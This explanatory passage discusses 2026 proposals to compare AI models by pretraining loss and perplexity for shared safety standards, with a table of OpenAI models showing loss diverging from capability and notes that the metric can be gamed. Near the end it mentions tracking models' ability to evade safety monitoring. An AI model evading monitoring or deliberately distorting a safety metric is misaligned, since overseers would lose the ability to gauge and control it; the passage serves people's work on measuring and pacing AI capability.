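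OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a simpler scale that month in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text, and use this to set shared safety standards. If a model gave probability p to the piece of text that came next, its loss is −log p, the same formula as Shannon's. Perplexity converts the average loss into a number of equally likely options, so an average of 3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is a score on one problem, and it can stand for general capability only if other abilities improve along with prediction.

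Pachocki published figures for 13 models, measured on OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. But the figures cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that they miss reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

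| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four models at predicting text but only third in capability. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

The choice of text seems to matter less. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested 19 models with public weights on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. The three sets of scores were strongly correlated, though scores on individual collections agreed less well. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress did not show up in perplexity.

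Developers could also make the number worse on purpose. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can have any level of capability. Kaplan supports sharing loss figures, but wants developers to also track capability once all training is complete, the ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.
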